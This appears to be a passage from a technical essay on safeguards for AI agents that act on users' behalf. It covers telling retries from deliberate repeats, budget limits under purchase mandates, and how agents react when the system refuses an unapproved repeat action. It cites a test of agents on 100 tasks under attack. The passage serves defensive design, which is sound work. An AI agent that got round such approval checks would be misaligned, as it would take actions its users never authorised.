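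No service can reliably tell a redelivered request from a deliberate repeat by examining the request more closely. Khan proves this with two cases that are identical from the server's side. In one, the network has delivered an old request again, so the server should do nothing. In the other, the user wants the action repeated, so the server should act. Any fixed rule gives the same answer in both cases and is wrong in one. A server that chose at random would be wrong at least half the time in one of them. The request therefore has to carry a marker that distinguishes a retry from a new action, and CapLease uses the confirmation event for this.

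A larger budget can cover repeats that the user plans in advance. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a newer version of Google's protocol, in which a user can sign an open mandate and leave the agent to shop within its limits. For each purchase, the agent signs a closed mandate that is valid once. Services that check mandates must also verify that the purchases together stay within the open mandate's limits on recurrence, budget and total amount, because counting uses of the closed mandates alone would not limit the total.

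The system refuses an unplanned repeat of an action until someone confirms it again, and agents don't always handle that refusal well. Xu and colleagues tested agents on 100 tasks under attack. The agents safely completed 9 when the system simply refused a call, 37 when the refusal came with structured feedback, and 55 when they used the stated reason to plan again. If the new billing key from ticket 17 leaked that same afternoon, the ledger would correctly refuse another replacement under the morning's approval. The agent would then have to recognise that it needs a new approval from the engineer, and the leaked key would keep working until the engineer approved the replacement.
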